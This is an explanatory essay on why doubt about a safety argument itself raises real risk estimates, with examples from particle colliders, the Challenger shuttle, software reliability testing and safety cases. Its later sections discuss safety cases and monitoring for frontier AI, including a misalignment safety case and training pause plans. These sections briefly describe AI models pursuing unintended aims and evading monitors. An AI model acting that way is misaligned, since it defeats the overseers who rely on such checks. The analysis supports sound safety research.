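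For a fleet, the average risk per trip can hide how many collisions there would be if the safety argument were wrong. Suppose the robot's designers argue that a collision has a one in a million chance per trip, and that there is a 0.001 chance that their argument is flawed and the real risk is 0.001 per trip. The average risk is about two in a million, twice the designers' figure. But a flaw would affect every trip, so over the fleet's ten million trips in 100 days, the expected number of collisions is ten if the argument is sound and 10,000 if it isn't.

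### Estimating the chance of a flaw

Ord and colleagues roughly estimate P(not A) from how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but a statistical model put it between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is only a starting point, because some retractions are for misconduct, many flawed papers are never retracted, and physics may differ from medicine.

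They suggest estimating three parts separately: whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Each has failed in the past:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats it.
- The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
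- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time when they give drugs, although they have every reason to be careful.

If the robot's designers are 0.9999 confident in the physics of braking, 0.99 confident in their model of the brakes and floor, and 0.999 confident in their arithmetic, the chance that all three are right is about 0.989. Nearly all the doubt comes from the model, so they should spend their time on it.

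P(X given not A) is usually harder to estimate. If the argument is flawed, the risk depends on what other evidence and protection people have, so the flaw doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. Designers can partly control this probability by adding other protection. For example, a robot that also has a soft bumper is less likely to injure someone if the stopping calculation is wrong.

### The collider arguments

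Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

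That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, after RHIC's operators had relied on the analysis for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in it. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe that. They corrected for this and got an even lower bound, 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion still held.

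The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was that it might create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this. Black holes as small as the LHC could make should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones that stopped inside the Earth or other bodies, which have survived. If they could lose their charge too, those able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers part of the risk that remains if the previous one fails.

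*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk could be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the risk given a flaw were below 10⁻³⁶.

Ord and colleagues calculate how low the LHC's risk must be for the experiment to be acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the world has 6.5 billion people, the total probability of a disaster that kills everyone must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X given not A), must therefore be below 0.15 percent. They conclude that the LHC's safety report was not enough on its own to justify going ahead.

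The verdict depends on P(X given not A), which is close to a guess. If it is 0.1 percent, the expected number of deaths is 650 and the experiment passes. If it is 1 percent, the expected number is 6,500 and the experiment fails. The formula is very good for showing that the real risk is not 10⁻⁹, but much less good for estimating what it is.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's 10⁻⁹ at face value, the remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁷. They also respond to the worry that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

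### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry, reported that working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one. The programme ended in 2011 after two losses in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39 percent at the engineers' figure and about one in a million at the managers' figure.

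Suppose a manager before the accident had been 99 percent sure that the argument for 1 in 100,000 was sound, and had used the engineers' figure in case it wasn't. The risk per flight would have been

(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,100. This is 11 times the official figure, although the manager was almost sure the official figure was right. A first loss on the 25th flight is also about 790 times as likely at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000, so the accident should have cut the manager's confidence in the argument from 99 percent to about 11 percent.

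Here P(X given not A) was available because people who knew the hardware had made their own estimate, though not a precise one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that there were no large statistical trials for Challenger, and that risk managers generally have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement. Rough numbers are still useful when the alternative is to treat the managers' argument as certain.

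### Why testing can't supply the missing confidence

Designers can rely on testing alone, without a safety argument, when the acceptable risk is moderate, but not when it is as low as aviation's one in a billion per hour. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single machine. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

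In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use a stricter target of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

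Engineers might try to save time by extrapolating. A program usually fails less often as programmers find and fix its bugs, so a curve fitted to its failure record might predict when it will be reliable enough. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

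Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. But aircraft controls receive at least ten inputs a second, and the warehouse robot's brakes probably do too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After a year without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of surviving the next year. It would have to run for about a billion hours without failing before its chance of failing in the next hour fell to one in a billion.

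Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Measuring reliability is still worthwhile. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that engineers can do so in at least one useful case, and warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

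### Prior evidence and proof

Designers know who wrote the program, how simple it is and how similar programs have performed, so they consider some failure rates more plausible than others from the start. The worst-case reasoning that Bishop and colleagues apply to an expert's confidence can take this knowledge into account, along with the program's operating record.

Suppose reviewers are 90 percent sure that the robot's braking program has no fault that can cause a failure, and the program then runs for a year without failing. In the worst case, its chance of failing in the next year is about 2.6 percent. A very unreliable program would probably have failed already, and one with a very rare fault probably won't fail next year either, so the worst case is a failure rate in between, about 0.7 failures a year. The 2.6 percent is much better than an even chance, but most of the improvement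 comes from the confidence the reviewers had before the year of operation.

A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification can raise that confidence. If the designers are 99.9 percent sure that the program is perfect, the chance that a fault in it ever causes a failure is at most 0.001, however long it runs. This bound is attractive for a large fleet, but it doesn't establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for the next hour, because an imperfect program could fail immediately.

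Designers can also back up a complicated program with a simple one that has been proved correct. If the main program fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in 10 million. This multiplication is easier to defend than multiplying two failure rates, because a perfect backup works even on inputs that make the main program fail, unless its specification is unsafe.

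### Adding doubts or answering objections

Engineers usually bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a way to write and judge these cases. A case's writers record every "defeater", a reason to doubt some part of the argument, and how they dealt with it.

One way to judge the finished safety case is to add up the doubt remaining in each claim. If the case needs 30 claims to be true and each has a probability of 0.99, then by the union bound, the probability that the case is wrong could be as high as 0.3.

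Assurance 2.0 also has a standard that doesn't depend on a total. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls it a "practical indefeasibility criterion for justified belief". Roughly, a case's authors may accept its conclusion when they have searched thoroughly for defeaters and no remaining objection could credibly change the decision. They then check that the remaining doubts really are small. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

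The weakness of this standard is that it depends on how well people search for objections. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom raised their objection to its safety argument, and no live objection of that kind was known until then. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler score with the same limitation, in which authors report how many defeaters they have resolved, for example 18 out of 20. That score is not a probability of 0.9, because the two remaining defeaters could be trivial or fatal, and the count leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

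The two standards work best together. Adding up the doubts shows when many small ones amount to a large one, which a search for individual objections can miss. The search can also find a doubt that nobody included in the sum.

### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most capable AI models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on such an argument, about the misuse of a model for cyberattacks. They chose the method because it was among the most developed for putting numbers on confidence, although at most two of the 19 practitioners in a recent study said they used it.

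Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put a meaningful number on confidence in a whole safety case. They estimated the probabilities of individual claims with a panel of language models that revised their answers after seeing one another's reasons. This makes the process easier to repeat, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Barrett and colleagues think comparisons can still be useful, because a company that doesn't know whether its confidence is 0.9 or 0.99 may be able to tell which claim is weakest and work on that one.

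In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman describes a safety case for a deployed model. The team listed nine ways that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could lead to serious harm, and wrote a couple of pages on each arguing that the risk was low. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 9 percent. The team also relied on monitoring to stop some of the scenarios, so a mistake about the monitoring could undermine several arguments at once. Bowman says that working on a real deployment revealed constraints that hadn't come up in earlier exercises with hypothetical models.

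Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more critical. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they compare safety cases about AI alignment with established practice in safety-critical industries and find significant limitations.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

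*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes several OpenAI guidelines that address the chance that a safety case is wrong. Someone outside the group that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and independently assess the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

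The dissent report serves the same purpose as the Shuttle engineers' estimate, since it gives the reviewers a second opinion on the risk if the main argument fails. How much it adds depends on how independent its author is. A colleague who uses the same test results and works under the same deadline could easily miss the same flaw. The pause plan is the kind of fallback that EDF lacked at Flamanville, but it depends on someone noticing the problem. The monitoring should reportedly catch known types of misaligned behaviour, but it is unclear how well it would catch a new type.

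### Proofs about a model of the world

Other researchers want to base AI safety on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification according to the model. The proof may set an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

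Such a proof gives P(X given A), where A consists of the premises that the world model is adequate, the specification covers the harms people care about, and the verifier is correct. The verifier's correctness is the easiest premise to treat as certain, because a proof checker can be a small program that many experts examine. The world model's adequacy is much harder to treat as certain. For example, a proof that the warehouse robot always stops in time would be worth little on a patch of spilled oil if the model contained only dry floors.

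Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to include probabilities and uncertainty about which description of the world is right, but it must still include a description close enough to reality. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, and that people can't model or measure the physical world completely enough to get strong guarantees about it. The objection seems right for a claim like "this AI will never harm anyone", but less convincing for the robot's brakes, where engineers know most of the relevant physics and can test the rest.

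Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, try to reduce dependence on a single model. Their proposed guardrail assigns a credence to each of many theories about the world and updates these as data arrive. Before the AI acts, the guardrail looks for theories that are still plausible and predict harm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the credence in the true theory provably never falls below δ times its starting value. If the true theory starts at 0.01 and δ is 0.001, its credence will stay at or above 0.00001 with 99.9 percent probability. If the guardrail blocks an action whenever any theory at or above that level predicts too much risk, it can't underestimate the danger as long as the true theory is among those it checks. It could also block many harmless actions, since a theory with a credence of 1 in 100,000 can be very strange.

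This method still treats some things as certain. The true theory must be on the list with a starting credence above zero, since no evidence can raise a credence of zero. The proof also assumes that the guardrail calculates the credences correctly, but a practical version would have to approximate them. Both proposals are more explicit about their premises than a typical safety case, which makes the premises easier to challenge.

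Many arguments can rely on the same premise, and all of them are affected if it is false. Digital signatures, for example, rely on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve in practice. If the company's robots accept any list of constraints that carries a valid digital signature, "nobody can forge this signature" is a premise in the safety case of all 1,000 robots. Reviewing each robot separately would not make that premise any more likely to be true.
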